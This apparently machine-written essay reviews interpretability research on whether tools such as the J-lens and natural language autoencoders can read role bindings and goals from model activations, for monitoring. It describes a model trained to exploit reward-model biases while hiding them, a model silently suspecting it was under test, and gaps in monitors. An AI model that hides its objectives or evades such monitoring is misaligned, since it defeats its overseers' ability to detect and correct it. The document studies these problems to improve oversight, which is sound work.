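Unbinding the protected party returns Bob + Dan in either case. A model that answers questions about both sentences correctly must therefore record more than who has which role.

One solution is to number the clauses, so that Alice is the protector in clause 1 and Carol the protector in clause 2. For the vocabulary of Zhang and McCoy, the options compare as follows:

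| Kind of entry | Features for up to two clauses | Shows who protects whom? |
|---|---|---|
| Filler and role | 159 | No |
| Filler, role and clause number | 318 | Yes |
| Whole proposition | 29,645 | Yes |

Clause numbers require far fewer features than whole propositions, although each clause adds another 159. They also make the list depend on the order in which the text states the facts. If the text mentions Carol and Dan first, all four entries for the people change, even though the facts are the same.

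Position features can also separate the two sentences, since Bob is the third word in one and the seventh in the other. The vectors that McCoy and colleagues studied might keep two clauses apart this way. The reader would again have to work out from the word order which words belong together.

Models seem to number the facts in a text when they answer questions about it. Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, gave Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B texts like "Alice loves Bob. Carol loves David." and recorded the activation at the end of a question about one of the facts. Two properties of the question, which fact it was about and which person in that fact the model had to name, together accounted for 82%, 65% and 70% of the variation in this activation, respectively.

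The number represents the order of the facts rather than the order of the names. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear.", Carol is the third person named but appears in the second fact. When the question was about someone like Carol, the activation was closer to the typical activation for the second fact than to that for the third in at least 96% of cases. This clarifies what the order tags in the earlier experiments represent, since most of those texts introduced one new person per fact and the two orders therefore matched.

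Zhou also tested whether the models use the number. Using texts that each listed four facts, he measured the average difference in activation between questions about one fact and questions about another. He then added this difference to the activation for a question in a new text. Qwen then answered from the intended fact in 84% of cases, Gemma in 54% and Llama in 36%. Random changes of the same size almost never had this effect.

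The two sentences about protectors require the combination of fact number and role, but these activations occur at the end of a question about a single fact, so they don't show that the full stop of a two-clause sentence contains all the pairings. They also don't contain the answer at the layers Zhou edited. When he copied a whole activation from one text to another, the model gave the word from the corresponding fact in the text he copied it into. A feature list at that point might read "second fact, person loved", and a reader would still have to find David in the text.

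## Testing a readout of active concepts for agent and patient

In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which describes the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, a way to turn any activation into a short list of ordinary words. It needs no trained dictionary, and each reading takes only one matrix multiplication per layer, so they suggest using it to flag worrying transcripts for review. But a reading of "model", "user", "plan" and "deceive" doesn't show who is deceiving whom. In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) tested whether the part of an activation that the J-lens reads contains this kind of information.

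### How the J-lens gives each word a direction

A small change to an activation in a middle layer alters the model's final-layer vectors at that word and at later words. For a small enough change, the effect is linear, so a matrix of slopes, called a Jacobian, describes it. Gurnee and colleagues average this matrix over word positions and 1,000 texts:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), over texts, positions t, and positions t′ at or after t

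The averaging cancels whatever is peculiar to one text. What remains is the general tendency of an activation to make the model say certain words, either immediately or later. To read an activation h, they multiply it by J(ℓ), rescale the result, and multiply that by W_U, the matrix the model itself uses to score every token in its vocabulary:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J(ℓ) h))

The readout is the list of top-scoring tokens. Each row of W_U J(ℓ) is the J-lens vector for one token, the direction in activation space that makes the model more likely to output that token.

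The vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has numbers, so enough J-lens vectors could be combined to rebuild almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define J-space as the set of points that can be built from only a few J-lens vectors, usually at most 25, with no negative weights. An activation's J-space component is the nearest point in that set, and it accounts for no more than 10% of the variance. The list of vectors that make up this component resembles an SAE's list of active features, except that each entry is labeled with its token. A concept without its own token has no entry, so "prompt injection" appears as "prompt" and "injection".

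### What J-space does, and what it leaves open

This small component has a large effect on some kinds of reasoning. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", "spider" appears in the readout although the text never mentions it. Swapping the "spider" component for "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts that needed an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Gurnee and colleagues compare J-space to the global workspace, which a theory from neuroscience describes as a small amount of information available to many processes at once.

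Other processing bypasses J-space. After researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French", the model identified a Spanish passage as French and named Victor Hugo as an author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. A companion post by Anthropic lists using correct grammar among the things a model can do without J-space.

Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the readout doesn't show how concepts fit together. A list with "spider", "legs" and "eight" shows which concepts are present, but they think it plausible that the model adds relations and roles that the lens can't detect. This matters for monitoring. In their examples, the J-lens returned "secretly" and "trick" in a model trained to write malicious code, and it picked up signs of a prompt injection when Claude read suspicious search results. The model was the deceiver in the first case and the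 target in the second, but someone who saw only a word such as "trick" couldn't tell which.

In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a collection of responses that Anthropic invited, Patrick Butlin and three co-authors suggest that a model's real workspace might have separate entries for a dog as agent and a dog as patient, which J-space could miss because it is built from tokens. But the definition of J-space doesn't rule out information about roles. The vocabulary includes words like "victim" and "culprit", the lens gives a separate reading at each word position, and the weights in J-space could carry information that the list of words doesn't.

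### Sentences that separate role from word order

Dawlah and colleagues begin with the example of a model that plans to deceive a user and a user who plans to deceive a model, but their experiments use plainer sentences about a doctor and a nurse, a teacher and a student, and a driver and a passenger. They tested Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B-IT. Only the last is tuned to follow instructions.

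The sentences come in groups of four. In each group, one person, the target, is the agent twice and the patient twice, and comes first in one sentence of each kind and second in the other. After each sentence, the model completes "Question: Who treated someone? Answer: The". The score is the logarithm of the probability of the target's name divided by that of the other person's. One group from the paper, with the doctor as the target, gave these scores:

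| Sentence | Doctor's role | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor treated the lawyer | Agent | +8.75 |
| The lawyer was treated by the doctor | Agent | +8.37 |
| The doctor was treated by the lawyer | Patient | −1.00 |
| The lawyer treated the doctor | Patient | −2.38 |

The design avoids a weakness of Zhang and McCoy's study, whose sentences always put the agent first. Here, a doctor mentioned first is the agent in the active voice and the patient in the passive. A linear probe can't recover the role by adding separate signals for word order and voice, because neither predicts it alone. For the probe to succeed, the activation must already combine them. Each model processed 2,400 sentences, which also included clefts ("It was the doctor who ..."), relative clauses and sentences about giving.

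### Reading the role at the end of the sentence

Dawlah and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the target's role from the activation at the end of the sentence, about three quarters of the way through the layers. Chance accuracy was 50%. They compared the full residual stream with its J-space component, built from 16 J-lens vectors, and with the remainder after subtracting that component. As a control, they used a random 16-dimensional subspace.

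| Model | J-space | Random subspace | Remainder | Full stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.587 | 0.643 | 0.984 | 0.989 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.573 | 0.589 | 0.949 | 0.975 |
| Gemma-3-27B-IT | 0.574 | 0.590 | 0.974 | 0.978 |

So nearly all the decodable information about roles lies outside J-space. Even with nonlinear probes, J-space did no better than the random control. These probes received the rebuilt J-space vector, including the weights, so someone who saw only the 16 words would have even less information.

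The evidence that J-space carries *less* than a random subspace is weaker. In both Gemma models the difference is under two percentage points, and the control isn't a close match. The random subspace uses the same 16 directions for every sentence, whereas J-space uses the 16 tokens that best fit each sentence. This variation could make a consistent signal harder for a linear probe to find in J-space. A fairer control would use the same procedure to choose 16 directions for each sentence from a large dictionary of random ones.

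The words in the readout also don't quite match the bag of concepts in the title. The most active tokens included meaningless fragments in addition to "sentence", "noun", "Passive" and "pronoun" in Gemma-3-27B-IT, and "verb" and "ambiguous" in Qwen. A reader who saw "Passive" could work out who treated whom by going back to the text, but the binding would then come from the text.

### Whether the models have a general role code

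These scores come from probes trained on sentences about the same pair of people as the test sentences. When Dawlah and colleagues trained a probe on two pairs and tested it on the third, accuracy at the end of the sentence fell below chance, to 0.283 for the full stream and 0.320 for J-space. They attribute this to their test setup, since it happened with every source of activations.

There is a good reason to expect trouble. The full stop belongs to neither person, so a probe there has to know whose role it is supposed to report. Suppose a model had a perfectly general code of the kind Zhang and McCoy fitted, with each noun multiplied by its role. The activations for "the doctor treated the nurse" and "the nurse treated the doctor" would then differ by

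(doctor − nurse) ⊗ (agent − patient)

The corresponding difference for the driver and the passenger would be

(driver − passenger) ⊗ (agent − patient)

The second factor is the same in both differences, but a probe trained on the first difference works on the second difference only if "doctor − nurse" and "driver − passenger" point in similar directions. If they are at right angles, the probe scores 50%, and if they point in opposing directions, it is wrong more often than right. A model could therefore fail this test even if it has a general role code.

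Thus neither the failure nor the near-perfect scores within pairs are good evidence about whether the model has a general role code. A model that represented "doctor treats nurse" and "nurse treats doctor" as two unrelated patterns would score just as well within pairs. Those scores show little more than that the model's representation at the full stop differs between the two events across different wordings.

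The paper reports that the J-space result is stable across random seeds and layers, but the scores it gives for Gemma-3-12B are also well below chance (0.313 to 0.330 for the random subspaces). These scores evidently come from the faulty test, so they don't strengthen the main result.

Transfer to a new pair was somewhat better at the target's own name, where it is clear whose role the probe should identify. Accuracy was 0.594 to 0.644 for the full stream and 0.510 to 0.524 for J-space. Dawlah and colleagues take this as evidence of a role direction that works for different people and lies outside J-space.

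These low scores are subject to a limit that the paper doesn't discuss. "The doctor treated the lawyer" and "The doctor was treated by the lawyer" are identical up to and including the word "doctor". None of these models can use later words, so the activation at "doctor" must be the same in both sentences, and no probe can read the role from it. If that is true of all the sentences that mention the target first, the best possible score is about 0.75. The full stream's scores would then correspond to about 69% to 79% on the sentences where the role was knowable, which is reasonable evidence for a partly shared code.

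The comparison with J-space is still hard to interpret, because in Qwen the random subspace scored 0.713 and the full stream only 0.594, even though a projection can't contain more information than the vector it comes from. With thousands of dimensions and about 1,600 training sentences, the probe on the full stream probably overfit to the two training pairs.

### Pushing the answer without moving the role

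Dawlah and colleagues next tried to change the roles. Their main method looks for the direction that most increases the score of one answer over the other:

r = average of ∂(z_doctor − z_lawyer) / ∂h, rescaled to length 1

Here z is the model's score for each name. They added this direction to the activation at the target's name to push towards agent and subtracted it to push towards patient.

A push could just make the model more likely to output "doctor", so they measured its effect on the gap in average score between sentences where the doctor is the agent and those where the doctor is the patient. In the example group, the agent sentences average +8.56 and the patient sentences −1.69, a gap of 10.25. A push that adds 1 to both leaves the gap unchanged, which gives a binding score of zero. If pushing towards agent instead raises only the patient sentences by 1, and pushing towards patient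 lowers only the agent sentences by 1, both pushes shrink the gap to 9.25 and the binding score is 1.

They compared the result with the effects of equal-sized pushes in a random direction, in a scrambled version of the role direction, and in the direction for someone the sentence doesn't mention, such as a chef. In Gemma-3-12B, the push in the role direction moved the answer by +0.94 towards agent and −0.99 towards patient, while a random push moved it by −0.01. But the binding score was −0.014, compared with −0.031 for the absent person. In Gemma-3-27B-IT, the strongest push gave a binding score of −0.181, compared with −0.216 for the absent person. In Qwen, the push didn't steer the answers in a consistent direction.

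Dawlah and colleagues conclude that these directions change the model's output about roles but not which entity it binds to each role. I would have been surprised by any other result, given how they built the directions.

The average covers sentences in which the doctor is the agent and sentences in which the doctor is the patient, so it captures whatever makes the model answer "doctor" in both. The formula also does not confine the direction to J-space. Subtracting average patient activations from average agent activations would give something closer to a role direction, but at the end of the sentence that direction was too unstable to meet the paper's standard.

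Their check on the strength of the edits also failed. They exchanged the J-lens components of two people, such as "doctor" and "nurse", which should have made the second name more likely as an answer. Its probability rose by 0.0012 in Qwen, 0.0048 in Gemma-3-12B and 0.0001 in Gemma-3-27B-IT, far below the required 0.05. If an edit can't change who the sentence is about, its failure to change that person's role means little. Dawlah and colleagues accept that the edits may have been too weak.

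One likely reason is that they edited a single layer at a single word, whereas Gurnee and colleagues made their swaps at every word and across a band of layers. The lens may also fit these models less well. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Neel Nanda (2026) found only a weak positive effect when his team swapped the answers Qwen3.6-27B was about to report. He regards the J-lens as a noisy approximation and expects its errors to matter more for editing than for reading. *J-Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2* reports that a simpler lens did better at every layer of GPT-2 small, a much older model.

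### Removing J-space

In the last experiment, Dawlah and colleagues removed the ten most active J-lens vectors from the activation at the target's name, then asked the model the role question and a question about which person matched a professional cue. The binding deficit is the share of the model's margin lost on the role question minus the share lost on the professional-cue question, so general damage from the removal should cancel out.

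| Model | Role accuracy before | Role accuracy after | Binding deficit | Deficit, random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.790 | 0.768 | 0.014 | −0.009 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.883 | 0.736 | 0.273 | 0.101 |
| Gemma-3-27B-IT | 0.990 | 0.740 | 0.275 | 0.006 |

The effect was clearest in Gemma-3-27B-IT, where removing J-space reduced accuracy on roles by a quarter, while a random removal of similar size had almost no effect. The negative result for Qwen is fairly convincing, because the J-space edit was about five times as large as the random one and still did little harm. Removing J-space at the end of the sentence had no noticeable effect in any model.

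Dawlah and colleagues count Gemma-3-12B as a second negative result, but its deficit is almost the same as the larger model's. They discount this deficit because the two kinds of question weren't equally difficult for the model and the random removal also did some damage. These problems make the result inconclusive rather than negative. The two kinds of question may also have been unequally difficult for the larger model. They report that its accuracy on the other question held at 0.920, and if it started near there, accuracy on the two questions differed by more than the permitted 0.02.

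Dawlah and colleagues also argue that success in one model shows the negative results in other models are real. This doesn't follow, because the lens might capture the workspace well in one model and poorly in another. They do point out that Gemma-3-27B-IT differs from Gemma-3-12B in both size and instruction tuning, so the comparison can't show which difference matters.

It is also unclear what the removal took away. When the doctor comes first, the activation at "doctor" can't yet contain a role. Any harm in those sentences must come from losing something the model needs later to connect the doctor to a role, perhaps part of the doctor's identity or an order tag. Separate results for targets that come first and second would show how much of the harm arises this way.

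### A second lens that also lists words

The deficit in Gemma-3-27B-IT was similar with another J-lens (0.299) and with a variant called the R-lens (0.280). In its review of earlier work, *A Bag of Concepts?* describes the R-lens as sorting directions by relation instead of by token, which would make it well suited to finding roles.

That description is wrong. Blank, Bhatia and Nanda (2026), in *R-lens: Making J-lens More Faithful on Early Layers*, present the R-lens as a drop-in replacement for the J-lens that still returns vocabulary tokens. It changes only how the slopes are calculated, by treating certain parts of the model as constant so that errors don't build up across layers. Their release notes, *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, call the two lenses "a matched pair on the same forward pass". The introduction to *A Bag of Concepts?* describes the R-lens correctly, so the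 error seems confined to one passage.

The error still affects how much evidence the agreement between lenses provides. The R-lens mainly improves readings in early layers, but Dawlah and colleagues ran their main tests much later in the model, where we would expect the two lenses to be more alike. They also used the R-lens on only one of the three models. Their study therefore includes no lens designed to show relations.

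### Asking before the sentence

In all these experiments, the question about roles came after the sentence, so nothing in the text had indicated that roles would matter when the models processed "doctor" or the full stop. Gurnee and colleagues found that what a model is asked before it reads a passage can determine what enters J-space. They gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When they asked it beforehand to predict the next word, it correctly gave an adjective, but "adjective" never appeared in the readout. When they instead asked beforehand what part of speech would come next, related words appeared at three positions in the same passage.

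A model might likewise represent who treated whom outside J-space while processing a sentence, and bring the roles into J-space only when it has to reason about them. Repeating the probes with "Who treated someone?" placed before the sentence would test this.

A monitor for deception would usually read a model's activations while the model was making its own plans. Planning may involve J-space more than reading about a doctor does, so the results on simple sentences can't settle what the monitor would find. Gurnee and colleagues don't consider J-space sufficient for monitoring, because a harmful behaviour that training had made routine might bypass J-space.

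## What reading a goal needs beyond a list of concepts

To know what a system is trying to do, an overseer needs to know more than which concepts are active in it. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers argues that goals and beliefs are propositional attitudes. Each combines a proposition, such as "Alice is safe from Bob", with an attitude towards it, such as wanting or believing it to be true. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active in a system, it might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Knowing the whole proposition isn't enough either, because a system that believes there is a war is very different from one that wants there to be a war.

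The argument doesn't depend on whether AI systems have minds. Chalmers defines attitudes loosely enough that even a thermostat has them, since it represents the room as being at 60 degrees and aims for 70.

### Thought logging

Chalmers proposes a long-term research target called thought logging. A thought logger would take the computational facts about an AI system, such as its weights, activations and inputs, and produce a running list of its attitudes. For a system guarding Alice, part of the log might read:

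- Judgement (credence 0.9): Bob intends to hurt Alice.
- Goal: Alice is safe from Bob.
- Judgement (credence 0.7): If I warn Alice, she will be safe from Bob.
- Goal: I warn Alice.

A complete log may be impossible, because a system that believes one thing arguably also believes endless trivial consequences of it. Chalmers would therefore log only the attitudes active at the time, or the most significant ones. He judges that existing methods each supply part of what a log needs:

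| Method | What it could contribute | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Causal tracing, which uses activation patching to locate a fact | Evidence that the model uses a particular proposition | It handles one fact at a time, chosen in advance, and only beliefs |
| Probes | Which propositions hold in the model's picture of a small world | Training them requires known answers, and they don't obviously extend to goals |
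| Sparse autoencoders | Concepts that nobody specified in advance | There is no general way to join the concepts into propositions |
| Written chains of thought | Whole sentences, sometimes with goals and probabilities | They are often unfaithful and incomplete, and only some systems reason this way |

He suggests combining the second and third methods, using an SAE to find the concepts and something like propositional probes to join them. But feature labels that sound like attitudes still need careful interpretation. For example, one feature in Claude 3 Sonnet is active when the model is being sycophantic, but a system can flatter people without having flattery as a goal, or even having the concept of it.

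Goals are also harder to read than beliefs because they depend more on how a system uses its internal states. Philosophers' theories of what an internal state represents mostly appeal to information (the state occurs when cats are around) and use (the state leads to behaviour directed at cats). This roughly matches the distinction between what a probe can decode and what a model uses. On the classic view, a system wants an outcome if it acts in ways that would bring it about, assuming its beliefs are true. A probe that matches activations to facts in a text can't show whether the system acts this way.

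### What {protect, Alice, Bob, threat} leaves open

Protection involves a protector, a protected party and a threat. Suppose a list contains "protect", "Alice", "Bob" and "threat", and each name has exactly one of the three roles. The system itself, or someone the list doesn't name, fills any role left over. The list is then compatible with nine goals:

| | Bob protects | Bob is protected | Bob is the threat |
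|---|---|---|---|
| Alice protects | Have both protect someone else | Have Alice protect Bob | Have Alice protect someone else from Bob |
| Alice is protected | Have Bob protect Alice | Protect both from someone else | Protect Alice from Bob |
| Alice is the threat | Have Bob protect someone else from Alice | Protect Bob from Alice | Protect someone else from both |

If the system is the only protector, we can rule out the first row and the first column, which leaves four goals. If Bob is also the only threat, the only goal left is "protect Alice from Bob". The second fact isn't enough by itself, because Alice could be the person in danger or the bodyguard. Likewise, if all we know is that Alice is the only protected party, Bob could be her bodyguard or her attacker.

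Role-filler features could supply these facts, but they would leave other questions open. Each goal has a negative counterpart, such as "don't protect Alice from Bob", so there are 18 propositions. The system might want, believe or suppose any of them, which makes 54 possible states. It might also believe that the *user* wants to protect Alice, in which case the goal is the user's.

Behaviour can distinguish some of these possibilities. Suppose the system has been guarding Alice against Bob and then gets good evidence that he is harmless. It should stop if its goal was to keep people safe and it believed Bob was dangerous, but carry on if it had a fixed goal of keeping Bob away from Alice. The same role-filler features could be active in both cases before the evidence arrives.

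### Using the list as a lead

A defender of concept lists can accept all of this and still argue that a list doesn't have to state the goal to be useful. If "Alice" and "threat" are active where neither is expected, an investigator knows what to look for and can work out how the two are related from the text, the training data or the model's behaviour.

A case in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) supports this reply. Claude Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. SAE features for "ends in 91" and "ends in 92" were both active, so a list of active features couldn't show where the answer came from. The researchers then estimated how strongly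 each feature affected the output and found that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool, and that this earlier answer outweighed the tool's result.

The hidden goal in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) is a harder test. The model learned from synthetic documents about an invented Oxford paper. That paper described 52 biases of reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. The biases included rewarding chocolate in recipes and penalizing advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of them and to hide this.

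Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an AI agent investigate a version of this model based on Claude Haiku 3.5. The agent had to show that the model knew its odd behaviours exploited documented biases. The SAE revealed features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the concept of reward-model bias. It didn't reliably improve the agent's success rate in any condition. Searching the training data worked much better. Agents that could search only the first-stage data often searched for "reward model" or something similar and found the Oxford documents almost immediately. Agents with access to all the training data did worse because they tended to assume the problem came from the later stages and looked there.

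Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also report that agents in an earlier study succeeded at this task with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but failed when the SAE's training data left out the synthetic documents. They worry that the successful SAE may have worked mainly as an elaborate search tool for incriminating documents.

So a list of concepts can give an investigator a lead if it includes the right concept and the investigator has a source that states the relation. The later SAE did not meet the first condition, because nothing about chocolate in recipes points to reward models. The second condition may not hold for other goals. These documents described the biases explicitly, but a goal that emerged from many small rewards might not appear in any document.

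### Readers that write sentences

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' main subject is a tool that describes activations in sentences. A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, has two parts, both based on the language model under study. The verbalizer takes an activation in place of one word in its prompt and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor reads only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the error

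L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

where h is the activation, z is the text and AR(z) is the reconstruction. An SAE compresses an activation into a list of features, and an NLA compresses it into prose.

This formula doesn't require the prose to be true or even readable. To get readable text, the researchers first trained both parts on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the passage before each activation. They then penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far from the style of those summaries. Without the summaries, some early runs produced garbled text even as the reconstructions improved. The finished NLAs accounted for 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

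In the hidden-objective audit, agents with an NLA could identify the root cause without any training data. Typically, an agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then read explanations that linked this to known biases of reward models. The NLA's training data did not include the Oxford documents, but its two parts started as copies of the model that had learned from them. Its explanations may therefore partly reflect what those copies had already learned, and not only the activation. The grading rule also rewarded evidence that the model *knew* about the biases, which is a belief. The evidence that it acted on them came from its behaviour.

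NLAs can pick up some beliefs that a model doesn't express. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested, and compared 16 evaluations with ordinary use. In ten of the evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts contained such signs, and in seven of those ten the model never voiced the suspicion. Steering the model towards or away from the idea of being tested changed the rate as expected. The method also flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from ordinary coding sessions, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The grader had apparently counted the topic of the conversation as a belief the model held. A list of concepts has the same ambiguity, because it doesn't show the model's attitude towards them.

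### How often the sentences are wrong

A verbalizer that writes a sentence about protection usually has to specify who protects whom, and it can get the roles backwards. It can also leave the roles unspecified, with a phrase such as "a conflict involving Alice and Bob".

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured errors in four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. A language model split each explanation into claims and checked them against the text up to the activation. In other tests, a model that saw only the explanation answered questions about the text's properties, such as its topic or tense, and picked the real continuation from ten candidates.

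| Model under study | Claims the text contradicts or doesn't support | Properties identified correctly | Continuation identified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 79.4% | 98.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 84.7% | 96.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 85.7% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 82.7% | 99.0% |

The explanations therefore carry a lot of information even though most of their claims fail the check. However, the check compares claims with the text, so a correct claim about something the model had planned or inferred but the text didn't state would count as an error.

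Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their Opus 4.6 NLA was more often right about themes than about details. Given a passage on Korean historical records, for example, it named a real chronicle that the passage didn't mention. In an example from Lek and colleagues, the text gives a performer's stage name and real name. The explanation correctly links a stage name to a real name, but it gives three other, conflicting versions of the real name. Who threatens whom is also a detail, so high accuracy on themes gives little assurance to someone monitoring for threats.

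Training may also do little to discourage reversed roles. A reversed sentence lowers the verbalizer's reward only if it worsens the reconstruction. Denning and colleagues found that a sentence's vector was closer to that of its reversed version than to that of its passive paraphrase, so the reward may drop only slightly.

Small factual changes to an explanation do seem to affect its reconstruction very little. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B by comparing pairs of explanations to see which gave a reconstruction closer to the real activation. The original explanation beat explanations of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. Against versions of itself with one claim changed, such as "trademark" to "copyright", it won 60.2% of the time (95% interval 47.1% to 72.8%), where chance is 50%. Such a change increased the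 angle between the reconstruction and the activation by an average of 0.06 degrees, from about 22 degrees.

This experiment assumes that the original explanation is true. Lek and colleagues' figure of 92.6% for an NLA on the same model makes that doubtful. If the changed claim was already false, replacing it with another false claim shouldn't matter, so the 60.2% may understate how well the reconstructor recognises true claims.

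The experiment also couldn't have tested reversed roles, because it counts a changed claim as false only if the new wording introduces something absent from the conversation, and swapping "Alice" and "Bob" introduces nothing. Denamganaï shuffled all the words of an explanation, which moved the reconstruction about seven times as far as a paraphrase did. This shows that the reconstructor responds to word order, but because shuffling destroys every sentence, it doesn't show what swapping two names would do.

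Lek and colleagues come closer with a measure that compares how likely a reader is to answer a question correctly from the right explanation and from the explanation of a very similar text with a different answer. Their example is the pair "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". An explanation that says only that someone lent a book fits both sentences, so it would score zero. Over the first few hundred training steps, the typical ratio of the two probabilities rose from between 2 and 3 to between 3 and 11. These figures are averages over twelve tasks on matters such as topic, sentiment, names and tense, so they don't show how often explanations reverse roles.

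A simple, direct test would be to run an NLA on many such pairs and count how often the explanation gives the right lender, the wrong one or neither. The pairs should include unlikely events, such as a patient treating a doctor, because a verbalizer is a language model and could fill in the usual roles from the nouns. A second test could swap the names in an explanation, reconstruct an activation from each version and add the difference to the model's activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did something similar with Opus 4.6. They told the model it would get a reward for even numbers, although the user had asked for an odd one. When they changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the explanation and steered with the difference, the model gave odd numbers more often.

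*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) describes extensions to NLAs that make fewer false claims and can read several layers and word positions together. Reading positions together could help with bindings that a model stores as matching tags at different words, since a reader given only one activation can't compare the tags. Bazzani and Mossing also found that long training can make NLAs worse at some auditing tasks, so better reconstruction doesn't guarantee a better monitor.

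### Bindings in the prompt and in the weights

Chalmers distinguishes attitudes that are active at the moment, which a neural network would encode in its activations, from standing attitudes, which it would encode in its weights. Most binding experiments concern pairings that the model has just read in its prompt, where an overseer can read them too. Looking inside the model would be most valuable for goals that come from training, because they might never appear in the prompt.

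The binding mechanisms found in prompts may not apply to bindings a model learned in training. An order tag records which pair the text mentions first, and a lookback fetches something stored at an earlier word. If a model learned from thousands of separate documents that Bob is a threat to Alice, the prompt has no pair to number and no earlier word to fetch from.

Models also have trouble reversing pairings they learn in training, a failure known as the reversal curse. A language model trained on the fact that Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone typically can't name Mary Stone's husband. But when a pairing is in the prompt, models can usually retrieve either member from the other. With "Tim loves tea" in the prompt, the models Gur-Arieh and colleagues studied could answer both what Tim loves and who loves tea.

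Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, suggest that the reversal curse comes from a failure to connect representations of the same entity in different roles. This is a slightly different sense of "binding" from matching an entity with its attribute. A model represents Mary Stone in its lower layers when it reads her name as the subject of a sentence, but in its upper layers when it predicts her name as the object. If training doesn't connect the two representations, a fact learned through one isn't available through the other.

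They tested this by training small transformers on invented facts. The training data gave each fact in both directions for some entities, so the models could learn the general rule, but in only one direction for others. The test asked for the reverse of these one-direction facts. When every entity had its own single vector, the models did well, with a mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1 for a right answer ranked first, 1/2 for one ranked second, and so on) between 0.81 and 0.98. When each entity instead had a two-word name and shared each word with other entities, accuracy on the reversed facts was 0.0%, regardless of the model's depth.

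Shared words cause a second problem. Let a and b be the model's vectors for two people, and let α and β be the patterns of neuron activity that produce them. One training step of size η changes a by

Δa = −η ‖α‖² g_a − η (α · β) g_b

where g_a and g_b are the gradients for the two people. The first term is the intended update. The second is interference from b, which grows with the overlap between the two patterns, so people with similar names disturb each other's records.

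Wang and Sun then trained models to predict an entity's internal representation instead of its name. This made reversal possible, although results got worse in deeper models and when more entities shared each word. A memory layer that separates the names improved results further, but it didn't help models that still predicted names, which supports their view that the mismatch between roles is the main obstacle. Wang and Sun used small models and artificial names, and they present their explanation of the reversal curse in large models as a conjecture.

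If they are right, a trained goal might be readable from only one of the entities it involves. A model that learned to protect Alice from Bob might represent Bob as a threat whenever a prompt mentions Alice, but not when it mentions only Bob. An investigator who read the activations at "Bob" could then wrongly conclude that the model had no such goal. Chalmers describes the same asymmetry in a model whose weights researchers had changed to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower, but the prompt "Rome has a tower called" didn't lead it to name the Eiffel Tower.

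The hidden-objective audit shows that knowledge from training can surface in activations, but the results depended on which token and layer the researchers examined. An NLA trained on a layer just before the middle of the model mentioned reward-model bias most often at the token that marks the start of the assistant's turn. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also trained NLAs on a layer two thirds of the way through, and these NLAs often mentioned specific biases but not the reward models that connected them.
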